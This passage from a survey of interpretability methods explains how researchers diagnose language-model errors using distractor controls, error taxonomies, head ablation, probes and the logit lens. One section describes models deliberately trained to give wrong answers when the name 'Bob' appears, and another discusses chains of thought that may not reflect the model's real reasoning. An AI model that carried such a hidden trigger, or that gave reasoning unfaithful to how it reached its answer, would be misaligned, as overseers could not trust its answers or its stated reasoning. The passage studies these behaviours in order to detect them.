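Many distractors change more than the name. "Judy's mother" repeats a name from the question, but it is also longer than a single unrelated name and mentions a family relationship. "Frank's mother" would be a fairer comparison because only the name differs. Four versions of the text can separate these effects for the question "What does Ana have?"

| Added sentence | What it adds to the previous version |
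|---|---|
| None | – |
| "The old market has a clock." | Length |
| "Frank's mother has a violin." | Another person with an item |
| "Ana's mother has a violin." | A name from the question |

If accuracy falls only in the last version, the shared name is probably responsible. If accuracy already falls in the version with the clock, additional text is enough to cause errors. The three added sentences should have the same number of tokens, and researchers need to check this for each model.

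**Frequency.** The last version also mentions Ana twice, so a model might favour her name because it appears more often. Aoki and colleagues added sentences to their five-step problems so that every name appeared equally often. Some names are also more common in training data, and researchers can control for this by using the same names in every role across the set of questions.

Swapping two names shows whether a model prefers one of them regardless of its role. Suppose the logit difference is r + b when Lisa gives something to Katie and r − b when Katie gives something to Lisa, where r is the model's preference for the recipient and b is its preference for the name "Katie" over "Lisa". The average of the two values is r, and half their difference is b. If the values were 0.02 and 3.6, r would be about 1.8, which is normal for GPT-2 Small, and b would be about −1.8, so the errors would come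 from a preference for "Lisa". If both values were near zero, the model would be failing to distinguish the roles for this pair.

The sentence order needs a similar swap. Trinley and colleagues put the technician's sentence before the customer's in one version and after it in another. A model that repeats the most recent pronoun then gets the first version wrong and the second right.

Comparing the probabilities of whole names can unfairly penalize names made of several tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token name gets 0.5 and a three-token name only 0.125. Mewes and colleagues averaged over tokens for this reason, but averaging can create the opposite bias. If the first token of a three-token name has a probability of 0.1 and the other two are certain, the geometric mean is 0.46 per token, so the name would score higher than a one-token name with a probability of 0.4.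 Using only names that are a single token in every model avoids both problems but leaves out many less common names, which need separate tests that compare names with the same number of tokens.

Researchers can test these controls on a model trained to make mistakes whenever "Bob" appears, because they already know that the name causes those mistakes.

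## How is a wrong answer assigned to a cause?

Unless researchers planted an error themselves, they have to work out its cause from the answer or from the steps the model wrote before it.

### Working back from the answer

Suppose a list has 12 people, and nine of them, including Ana and Ben, have a vegetable. If the question is how many people other than Ana and Ben have one, the right answer is 7.

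| Answer | Most likely explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | No mistake | Counted Ana and Ben but skipped two others |
| 9 | Counted Ana and Ben | Took a hammer and a violin for vegetables |
| 6 | Skipped one person | Didn't classify an onion as a vegetable |
| 8 | Unclear | Took a hammer for a vegetable; left out only one of Ana and Ben; counted both but skipped someone else |

How far we can trust these explanations depends on how common each mistake is. Suppose a model ignores the words "other than Ana and Ben" in 5% of questions, skips each person with a vegetable 1% of the time, and mistakes each of the three other items for a vegetable 1% of the time. More than 99% of its answers of 9 will then come from ignoring those words. But about 87% of its answers of 8 will come from mistaking an item for a vegetable, and the other 13% from ignoring those words and skipping someone.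 Researchers rarely know these rates, so they usually can't calculate such percentages for a real model.

Researchers can design the question so that each suspected cause predicts a different answer. If the question excluded five people with vegetables instead of two, and seven others had one, the correct answer would be 7 and ignoring the exclusion would give 12, which is too far off to be confused with a single slip. Varying the number of excluded people provides even better evidence. If the answer is 2 too high with two people excluded, 3 too high with three and 5 too high with five, the model is almost certainly ignoring the exclusion. Gautam and colleagues applied the same rule to pronouns by leaving out cases where repetition and bias predicted the same wrong answer.

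Quantities can also identify the person the model missed. If Ana has 1 carrot, Ben 2 onions, Carla 4 leeks and David 8 cabbages, every combination of people has a different total. An answer of 13 instead of 15 means the model left out Ben's onions, provided it added correctly. But the quantities double with each person, so the twelfth person would need 2,048 vegetables and the task would become a test of addition.

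A wrong answer with more parts can rule out more explanations of the error. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle and asked it to propose small edits to the program. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it produced exactly that wrong grid.

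This method reproduced 49.1% of the human errors examined and about half of the AI models' errors. In one case, a person had apparently selected the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Even with whole grids, the cause is often ambiguous, because the method found a median of two different programs for each human error it could reproduce. In 1.7% of these errors, the program fitted every example the person had seen, so the answer was arguably as good as the official one. LeGris and colleagues also note that a matching program describes a rule that gives the answer, but not how the person arrived at that rule.

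### What chance alone would produce

Researchers who look through many wrong answers will find patterns, some of which would appear even if the errors were random. In multiplication, for example, a wrong digit can be any of nine digits, and four of those have the same parity as the right one. A model that chose wrong digits at random would therefore keep the right parity 4/9 of the time, or 44.4%.

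Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, with factors of one to four digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of these wrong digits had the right parity. Wrong digits picked at random would have the right parity only 44.4% of the time, so the errors were not random.

In the units column, the figure was 89.8%, which looks almost as impressive. But a product is odd only if both factors are odd, so most products end in an even digit, and the model mostly wrote even digits there too. Two even digits have the same parity whether or not the model has worked anything out. Bolton and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline from the model's own habits. If P(d) is how often the model writes digit d in a column, and the right digit is y, the baseline is

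b(y) = (sum of P(d) over the wrong digits with the same parity as y) / (1 − P(y)).

For example, if a model writes each even digit 16% of the time and each odd digit 4% of the time, the baseline for a right digit of 4 is 0.64/0.84, or 76%. Averaged over the actual errors, the baseline was 79.1% in the units column, so 89.8% is only modestly above it. In the tens column, the baseline remained about 44%.

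The same data can test a proposed cause. Earlier work on addition suggested that a model represents the carry from the columns on the right as a slightly noisy number and rounds it down. If the true value is 2.98 and noise turns it into 3.02, the model carries 3 instead of 2, and the digit is one too high. Errors should then be most common when this value is close to a whole number. When Bolton and colleagues fitted this explanation to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, it predicted the errors worse than a constant error rate did.

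They suggest instead that the model tracks whether a digit is even or odd (its parity) more reliably than the digit itself, but they have not yet looked for this inside the model. The pattern also doesn't hold in every model or column. Qwen3.5-0.8B kept the right parity in only 69.5% of its tens-column errors, although it was slightly more accurate overall than Qwen3.5-2B. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B kept the right parity no more often than expected by chance. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, most errors in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns were off by one, which always changes the parity.

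A method of analysis can also create a pattern. LeGris and colleagues used a procedure that could only shorten programs or leave them the same length. For puzzles with human-written reference programs, it produced programs for wrong answers that were 19.1% shorter than the originals. In a control run on right answers, the programs were also 5.2% shorter, so only the remaining 13.9 percentage points can be evidence that people oversimplify.

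### Finding the first wrong step

If the model writes out its steps, researchers can compare them with the generator's. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* is the most detailed study of this kind. Its seven task families are coin flips, joining the last letters of words, multiplication, long sums, object counting, and two tasks in which the model follows a short Python program. The researchers gave four small models worked examples in a standard format so that they could match each step to the correct one.

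They looked for the first mistake in each solution. If x is the question, r₁ to rₙ are the steps and y is the answer, the probability of a fully correct solution is

P(r₁ | x) · P(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · P(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ).

Each step depends on everything before it, so later errors may only be consequences of the first.

For coin flips, the researchers distinguished eight error types.

| Error type | Example |
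|---|---|
| Wrong initial state | The coin starts heads up, but the model writes tails up |
| Wrong name | "Alexander" instead of "Matthew" |
| Wrong action | Ethan flips the coin, but the model writes that he doesn't |
| Wrong current state | Nobody flips, but heads up becomes tails up |
| Wrong update | Samuel flips the coin, but the model doesn't turn it over |
| Too few steps | The model stops after 49 of 50 people |
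| Too many steps | The model adds a person |
| Wrong final copy | The last step ends with tails up, but the answer is heads up |

With 50 flips, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were wrong names. A model that writes the wrong name may then look up the wrong person's action. The other models did not all make the same kind of mistake.

| Model | Accuracy at 50 flips | Most common error type | Share of errors |
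|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2% | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 51.2% | Wrong name | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | Wrong final copy | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | Wrong name | 100% |

The last row covers very few errors, so the other rows are more informative, especially when compared with chance. A model can get a name, action, state or update wrong at any of 50 steps, so if mistakes were equally likely everywhere, each of these types would account for about a quarter of the errors. Wrong names account for well over a quarter. Llama 3's errors are even less evenly spread, because it has only one opportunity per question to miscopy the final state.

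In all 28 combinations of model and task, one or two error types accounted for more than half of the errors. In object counting, the main error was a wrong name. In multiplication, the main errors were using the wrong digit and shifting a partial product by the wrong number of places. In the three tasks for which the researchers plotted results by length, these main types became more frequent as the number of steps grew, while the others changed little.

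### Removing attention heads

The researchers then tried to find out which parts of the model produced the wrong names. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and checked how this changed the model's prediction at the point of the error.

Apart from the heads needed for any sensible prediction, the heads that supported wrong names were almost entirely different from those that supported right ones. Removing any one of four heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6, though this result came from only ten errors. The researchers repeated the test on coin flips and multiplication, using new samples of 100 wrong and 300 right predictions for each task. Removing one head corrected many of the wrong predictions and largely preserved the right ones. For the corrected predictions, the model must have had the information it needed,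 but other heads had outweighed it.

The researchers turned this into an automatic correction method. When the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, a small classifier chooses three heads from a list of 8 to 10. The method removes each head separately and takes a vote on the next token. The researchers also tested a version that received the exact locations of the errors. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks.

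| Model | Unchanged | Automatic detection | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Two controls suggest that the choice of head matters. Removing randomly chosen heads from the same list helped less. Forbidding the model's first choice of token and sampling another barely helped on coin flips and hurt multiplication, so the gains don't come merely from a second try.

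Much of the possible gain depends on knowing where the error is, which is easy only when a program has generated the question. Each task had 100 test questions, so small gains on single tasks are uncertain. Llama 3 got none of the hardest multiplication problems right with or without the correction, presumably because the model had no right answer for the correction to restore. The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and ordinary chains of thought. In smaller follow-up tests, automatic correction raised the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 60.1% to 64.5%, and that of a small reasoning model on three tasks from 43.6% to 47.6%.

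### The first wrong quantity

The order of the steps is fixed in the coin-flip task, but in many word problems the model also has to decide what to calculate next. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a generator for such problems in *Physics of Language Models*. In one problem, the model has to find how many backpacks a school has, when the number of film studios and the number of backpacks in each studio depend on other quantities in the text. The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step and identify the first wrong quantity. All calculations use remainders after division by 23, to keep arithmetic slips from causing many errors.

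Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on these problems. The models solved about 99% of new problems of the kind they had trained on, and most somewhat longer ones. When they failed, they had often started to calculate a quantity before the quantities it depends on were available.

Ye and colleagues trained nearly linear probes to read from the model's activations whether a quantity was ready to calculate. Over all quantities, the probes were right about 99% of the time. When the model's first wrong quantity was not ready, they were right only 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the test. In the remaining cases, the probes classified the quantity as ready, which matches the model's mistake. A second probe, for whether a quantity was both ready and needed, was right in only 40% to 61% of the corresponding cases. Ye and colleagues conclude that many errors come from the model's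 internal state rather than from chance in choosing the next word.

A better baseline for this comparison would be the probe's accuracy on quantities that the model handled correctly and that are as difficult as the first wrong ones. Accuracy over all quantities includes many easy cases, while models probably make mistakes on hard ones, where the probe may also be less reliable.

Some mistakes were detectable even earlier, before the model wrote its first step. When the researchers changed the question about a problem, the models sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need, and a probe had already classified most of these as necessary. In the failures that Ye and colleagues show, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o also calculated unnecessary quantities or tried to calculate quantities too early. The activations of these two models are not public, so nobody could check whether the internal cause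 was the same.

The first wrong step does not always cause the wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes what can happen when researchers insert a mistake into a chain of thought. In one example, a woman has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but in the altered step she buys 7 and has 12. The model may continue with 12, point out the mistake, or continue with 8 without mentioning it. To check whether the first wrong step alone caused the wrong answer, researchers can replace it with the right one and let the model continue. If the answer is still wrong, there must also be a later error.

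### Planting an error

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". They used 12 datasets and eight base models, which made 96 models in total.

| Question | Wrong rule for "Bob" |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high |
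| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if it is east of Greenwich |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of positive words |

Even with a planted error, an answer shows which rule the model followed only if the right rule and the wrong rule give different answers. Bob's rule about hemispheres gives the same answer as the right rule for Tokyo ("yes"), but the opposite answer for New York and for Sydney.

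Mallen and colleagues used the models to test whether linear probes could recover the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. They trained probes on prompts with "Alice" and applied them to prompts with "Bob". They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the gap recovered is

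(A − F)/(C − F),

where A is the probe's AUROC, C is the level for truthful contexts and F is the level for untruthful ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between levels of 0.53 and 0.87.

The right answer was therefore usually still present in the activations, especially in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes predicted the model's wrong output instead. A researcher who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model hadn't learned the facts, but it had learned to give a different answer when one name was present.

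The researchers also built a detector using only easy questions with "Alice". It distinguished hard questions with "Bob" from hard questions with "Alice" with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector was probably responding to more than the difference in name, because it did worse on the three datasets where the models had barely learned to behave differently for Bob.

Those datasets also show that planting an error can fail. For questions about the capitals of regions, the AUROC was 0.93 in truthful contexts and 0.89 in untruthful ones, a gap too small to measure recovery reliably. Recovery also depended on the training method. Most of the models received only a small adjustment to their weights, which may have left their original knowledge largely intact. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best probes recovered 69% of the gap on harder questions, compared with 76% for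 the same models after the small adjustment.

### Does the model use the steps it writes?

Looking for the first wrong step makes sense only if the written steps affect the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a fully consistent chain of thought could be an explanation written to fit an answer the model reached another way. To test whether the steps affect the answer, researchers have to change a step and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

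The results depend on the task and the test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answers to 486 medical questions less than 2% of the time. Single steps were therefore rarely essential, but the chain of thought as a whole may still have helped. Removing a step makes no difference if another step contains the same information or the model can work out the missing step again.

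*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests whether a model relies on a reasoning step by changing the model's activations instead of the text. If the model relies on the step, the change should switch its answer to a particular alternative. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed this test, compared with 11.3% for changes at random positions. Editing the text, which is the usual test, gave 88.2% on the same problems, so it probably exaggerates how much the model relies on its steps. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, only 54.8% of steps passed, and the share fell from 68% in two-step problems to 30% in six-step ones.

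The objection is less serious for long coin-flip problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, and small models can hardly track 50 flips without writing anything down. The head removals provide more direct evidence. With perfect error detection, correcting Qwen2.5-7B's wrong steps as it wrote them raised its accuracy on coin flips from 48.3% to 81.2%, so many of those steps must have contributed to the wrong answers.

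### Who chooses the categories?

Suppose a model writes "Alexander doesn't flip" when it should have written "Matthew doesn't flip". The coin-flip scheme classifies this as a wrong name. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, would probably classify it as confusion, a category for information attached to the wrong person or thing. Its categories came from automatic clustering of more than 30,000 faulty steps. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adapts a scheme for students' programming mistakes, in which the same error would probably be a "mental typo" or sloppy work. That label already suggests a cause, although the evidence is the same.

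The number of categories also affects the results. If the coin-flip scheme had a single category for wrong names, actions and states, that category would account for at least 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. If it instead split wrong names into those of people who acted earlier, those of people who acted later and those not in the problem, there might be no dominant type. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a language model to explain each error, propose types and merge them. Its scheme allows only one main fault per error, so when an error has two causes, only one is recorded.

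Researchers can at least check whether two people working independently assign the same labels, but they need to compare the rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. If both people put 80% of errors into one category and 20% into another, they would agree on 68% of errors by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

Even a label that everyone accepts, such as "wrong name", may describe only where the error occurred and not why the model wrote "Alexander". The model may have mixed up two steps because names recur. In the ten-step example in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, only four people take part, and "Ethan flips" appears three times, followed by Matthew the first time and Daniel the second. A model that locates its current step by matching "Ethan flips" could easily continue from the wrong occurrence. If this is the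 cause, wrong names should become much rarer when every person acts only once. If they don't, the model may have trouble with particular names or with the length of the list, and a researcher can vary each of these separately. Removing a head can show that it contributed to the wrong name, but not what information it was using.

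## What is happening inside a model when it answers wrongly?

A model that answers wrongly may still have worked out the right answer at some point. Even a full chain of thought may not show whether it did, so researchers also look for the right answer in the model's activations.

### Three tools and one count

Suppose a model reads the usual list of five people, followed by "The number of people with a vegetable is". The right continuation is "3". At the last word of the prompt, each layer produces a vector of activations h, which has 4,096 numbers in some models with 8 billion parameters. After the last layer, the model gives every token t a score, called a logit:

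logit(t) = uₜ · h.

Here uₜ is the token's row in the output matrix, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The model usually outputs the token with the highest score.

To fit a **linear probe**, researchers choose weights w and a constant b that bring w · h + b as close as possible to the right count across many lists. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses the count. If the probe fails, the model may still encode the count in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

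The **logit lens** applies the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last. Suppose the correct count is 3 and the model answers 4. If "3" scores highest at layer 20 and "4" scores highest at the end, the layers in between raised "4" above "3". If "3" never scores highest, the earlier layers may still contain the correct count in a form that only later layers can convert.

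**Activation patching.** Researchers copy activations from one run into another and check how the answer changes. If Ben has a leek instead of a hammer, the right answer is 4. They run the model on this second list, but replace the output of one component with its output from the original list. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, measure the effect as

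(Dₚ − D₂)/(D₁ − D₂),

where D is the logit of the original answer minus the average logit of its two main rivals. D₁ comes from the original list, D₂ from the second list and Dₚ from the patched run. If these are 2, −1 and 0.5, the patch has restored half of the preference for "3". This shows that the component affects the answer. A patch without any effect proves less, because another component may do the same job. The patched run also combines activations that might never occur together naturally.

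### Three explanations of a mistake

| Explanation | Linear probe for the right answer | Logit lens | Most useful intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never computed the answer | Fails in every layer | The right answer never leads | Supply the missing result |
| It computed the answer but did not express it | Succeeds | The right answer never leads | Change only how the model turns activations into tokens |
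| A faulty mechanism outweighed a sound one | Succeeds | The right answer may lead, then lose | Weaken the faulty component or strengthen the sound one |

More than one explanation can apply to the same mistake. The hardest to establish is that the model never computed the answer, because a different kind of probe might still find it. Dai and Fan's results are compatible with this explanation for sequences too long for a model's counting capacity, where their readouts recovered the exact count at most 11% of the time.

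### Letter counts that lose out in the last layers

Datta and colleagues gave models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so a model that always answered "1" would score 33%. Accuracy was close to chance. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models almost always answered "1", and Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

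Probes could still recover the right count from the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, including for words whose letters the model miscounted. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90% in the early layers for letters within a single token, but below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had been lost by that point.

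The researchers then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers from each of two models. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened mainly in the last two layers. The final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points, and its feed-forward network (the part that processes each position separately) added 8. The previous layer's feed-forward network added 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the change came from the final feed-forward network, which added about 7.5 percentage points.

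Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the right answer. But the gap also widens if both answers become more likely and the wrong one gains more. They selected only questions the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end. If Qwen's final layer simply favours "1", the same components would help whenever "1" is right, and "bias towards 1" would be a more accurate description than suppression. Measuring the gap on questions the model got right would help to distinguish the two explanations.

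Patching provides some separate evidence. When the researchers copied the output of one head in Qwen's final layer from the original prompt, the preference for the right answer fell by 10 to 15% on the scale above. They found no single head that carried letter information to the end of the prompt. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and models trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns.

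Other counting studies also place the problem late in the model. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), the wrong answer became fixed 85 to 93% of the way through the layers in the three models that failed. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a study of models that process images, found that probes for the right count reached full accuracy in earlier layers than probes for the model's answer. *RepProbe* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final activations of models that count repeated actions in videos. The probe read the count far more accurately than the models reported it, although the output matrix receives the same activations.

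### Garcia's cats

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that models compute counts but store them in a direction that the output matrix doesn't read. In the main test, models count the cats in a passage that also mentions similar animals, such as dogs. The test uses 20 passages for each of the 216 combinations of six counts, three distractor settings, four lengths and three spacings, for a total of 4,320 prompts.

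In Qwen3-8B, the best linear probe explained 99.7% of the variance in the counts (R² = 0.997), with a typical error of about 0.2 cats. At the first layer tested, the probe explained 97.7%, but its typical error was nearly 0.6 cats, too large to round reliably to the correct count. These probes read the average activation over the words for the cats, so the researcher had already located the cats. In a separate test with counts from 1 to 9, a probe that read only the end of the prompt gave the right number 96% of the time.

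Garcia then compared the probe's direction w with the output rows for numbers. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The absolute cosine averaged 0.016, and no layer's average exceeded 0.032. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), or 0.012 for d = 4,096, so the probe's direction was hardly closer to the output rows than a random one. For comparison, a probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115.

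The low cosine can't fully explain the errors, because it was still only 0.015 on more natural counting prompts, where Qwen3-8B got 88.7% right. A probe direction from an early layer is also weak evidence about the output, because later layers can convert the count into another form.

### Repairs that depend on the scoring

The more direct evidence comes from two repairs. The first retrains only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 parameters. This can improve how the model reads out its count, but not the count itself. The second adds small trained adjustments to the attention weights in every layer, using 7.67 million parameters. Garcia scored both repairs in three ways: by the model's preferred token among the nine digits, its preferred token among all 152,000, and the first number it wrote when generating text freely.

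| Qwen3-8B | Nine digits | All tokens | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention adjusted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The retrained rows more than quadrupled accuracy when the model had to choose a digit, which is good evidence that the final activations contained usable information about the count. The retrained rows had no effect in free generation because the model began with words such as "Let's see". When Garcia allowed only digits, accuracy returned to 59.2%.

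The 60.3% comes from a version of the row repair trained to outscore all other tokens. Free generation starts by choosing among all tokens, so this version should also do well there on the same prompts. The 0% is a result for the ordinary row repair, so it does not show that retraining digit rows cannot work in free generation.

It is less clear why adjusting attention works. Garcia argues that it strengthens the count signal before the signal reaches the output, because the right digit rises to the top of the logit lens in the last layer. But in a comparison with one training run per variant, adjusting the feed-forward networks gave 96% accuracy in free generation, even though the right digit had a median rank of 3,384. Adjusting one set of attention weights, the keys, put the right digit at rank 1 but gave 49.5% accuracy. The rank therefore does not explain the accuracy. Training on counting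 questions may also have taught the model to count better or to answer in the required format, rather than helping it output a count it already had.

How badly the unchanged model counts depends heavily on the test.

| Prompt and scoring | Accuracy of unchanged Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, best of nine digits | 11.3% |
| Plain prompt, up to 8 tokens, first number counts | 38.8% |
| Plain prompt, up to 15 tokens | 0.1% |
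| Matched prompts for the main comparison, free generation | 7.2% |
| Natural counting prompts in chat format, up to 15 tokens | 88.7% |

Garcia warns against comparing these figures directly, because the prompts and scoring rules differ. But a range from 0.1% to 88.7% means many "counting errors" depend on how the model had to answer. A model that runs out of tokens while writing out its count has not necessarily miscounted.

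The pattern did not extend to school maths problems. Probes at the end of the question had an R² between about −0.1 and 0.06, so they found essentially no trace of the answer. The model had probably not computed it yet, in which case a better readout could not have helped.

### Sound heads and faulty ones

Rai and colleagues tested the third explanation, that faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones, using a task on closing parentheses. Each prompt contains a line of code such as "print(str(str(123", and the model must close all the open parentheses. Each run of one to four closing parentheses is a single token, so the model must choose among four tokens. All seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, scored 100% with one or two parentheses, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

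The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and each neuron separately and checked which of the four tokens it favoured most. Most of the accurate components were accurate in only one of the four cases. But in CodeLlama-7b, one head was almost 100% accurate in every case, while the whole model averaged 96%. Components also tended to raise the scores of right and wrong tokens together, so the answer depended on the sum of many imprecise contributions.

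If faulty heads were outweighing sound ones, strengthening the sound heads should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening 10 heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. The models stayed nearly perfect with one and two parentheses when the same heads were strengthened, so the change did more than push them towards longer closings.

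Strengthening 60 attention heads in GPT-2 Small did not fix its errors with four parentheses, although GPT-2 Medium had similar heads and did improve. In Pythia-6.9b, two sets of four heads with no head in common could each raise accuracy to about 100%, so a model can contain several sound mechanisms and still answer wrongly.

The jump from 0% to 100% is less dramatic than it looks because the 150 test questions for each case are nearly identical. Only the number inside the parentheses changes, so a small shift can change all the answers at once. Gains on arithmetic were smaller and less consistent. Pythia's accuracy at multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, and Llama 3 8B's at addition from 82.3% to 84.3%, while GPT-2 XL still got no addition problems right. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

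The results fit those from coin flips, where removing single attention heads corrected many wrong names. Both kinds of intervention used components the model already had, without retraining it.

### Detecting a wrong sum before the model writes it

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested whether a model's activations could show that its answer was about to be wrong. Gemma 2 2B was given three-digit addition problems, and probes were trained on its activations at the equals sign. One set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another the first digit of the correct answer. Both were more than 90% accurate in the deeper layers.

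Half of the model's answers were wrong. The second set of probes must have identified the right digit for at least 80% of those questions, even if all of its mistakes fell on them. The simplest linear probe failed because the model arranges digits roughly in a circle, with 9 next to 0. A researcher who had tried only that probe might have concluded that the model didn't represent the right answer.

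A probe could also succeed by doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues found that the digits of both numbers were already readable in layer 5, with 88 to 100% accuracy, but the sum became readable only much later. If the probe were adding the numbers, it should have succeeded in the early layers too. The researchers still do not claim that the model stores a clean copy of the right answer. They think the probes more likely refine partial, noisy information.

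Probes that predicted whether the answer was right reached over 90% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues applied them to written steps in school maths problems without further training, accuracy was still about 85%. They then used one probe to choose which of 685 steps the model should redo. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. Detecting errors was much easier than getting the model to correct them. With the best prompts, the model corrected only 21 of the 178 wrong steps, though it left all 22 right ones unchanged.

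### When a probe can read the answer

A probe learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and some of its success may come from that training. So the fact that a probe can read an answer from a model does not by itself show that the model "knows" it.

A control task tests whether a probe could succeed by memorisation. It gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks. They argued that memorisation could not help because no word appeared in both the training and test sets. That rules out memorising whole words, but "apple" could be in one set and "apples" in the other, so a probe might still learn the letter counts of shared pieces. Garcia shuffled the labels, and R² fell from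 0.990 to about zero.

Counting the cases where the probe is right and the model is wrong can also mislead. If a probe is right on 95% of lists and the model on 60%, and their errors are unrelated, 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of lists will be such cases. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* found almost exactly the number expected from this calculation in every model, so the number by itself was not evidence of a hidden correct count. The more informative test used only the lists the model got wrong. On these, probes recovered the right count 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% after shuffling the labels and 11 to 26% for always giving the most common count. Probes for the number the model wrote were right only 40 to 76% of the time.

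Suppose a probe reads 4 when the correct count is 3. The model may have stored the wrong count, or it may have stored no count, in which case the probe's output is only a guess. The probe can be equally confident in both cases, but a split-half check can help tell them apart. Researchers divide the training lists into two halves, train a new probe on each, and compare the two on lists where the original probe was wrong. Both new probes should usually read 4 if the activations encode 4, but their readings should often differ if the activations encode no count.

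Two probes that guess 2 or 4 with equal probability will agree half the time by chance. Probes may also agree because both learned the same shortcut, such as predicting more vegetables for longer texts. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that the model uses what the probes read, but frequent disagreement is good evidence against a clear stored count, provided each half has enough training data.

Garcia added 100 to the logit of whichever digit the probe predicted, which raised accuracy among the nine digits to 98.7%, the same as the probe's. But an addition that large forces the model to output whichever digit the probe predicts, so the result shows only that the probe is accurate. A better test is to change the count stored in the model's activations and check whether the answer changes to match. When Dai and Fan did this, the answer changed in only some models.

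### Causal features on unfamiliar prompts

If a feature causes a model's right answers, it should help predict when the model will fail on new kinds of prompt. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

In one task, William and Elizabeth are at a school, William gives away a computer, and the model must name the recipient. The model can solve this by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. To find the part of the activations that holds this information, Huang and colleagues searched for directions along which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer as expected. For example, if the swap replaces "first" with "second", the model should name the other person.

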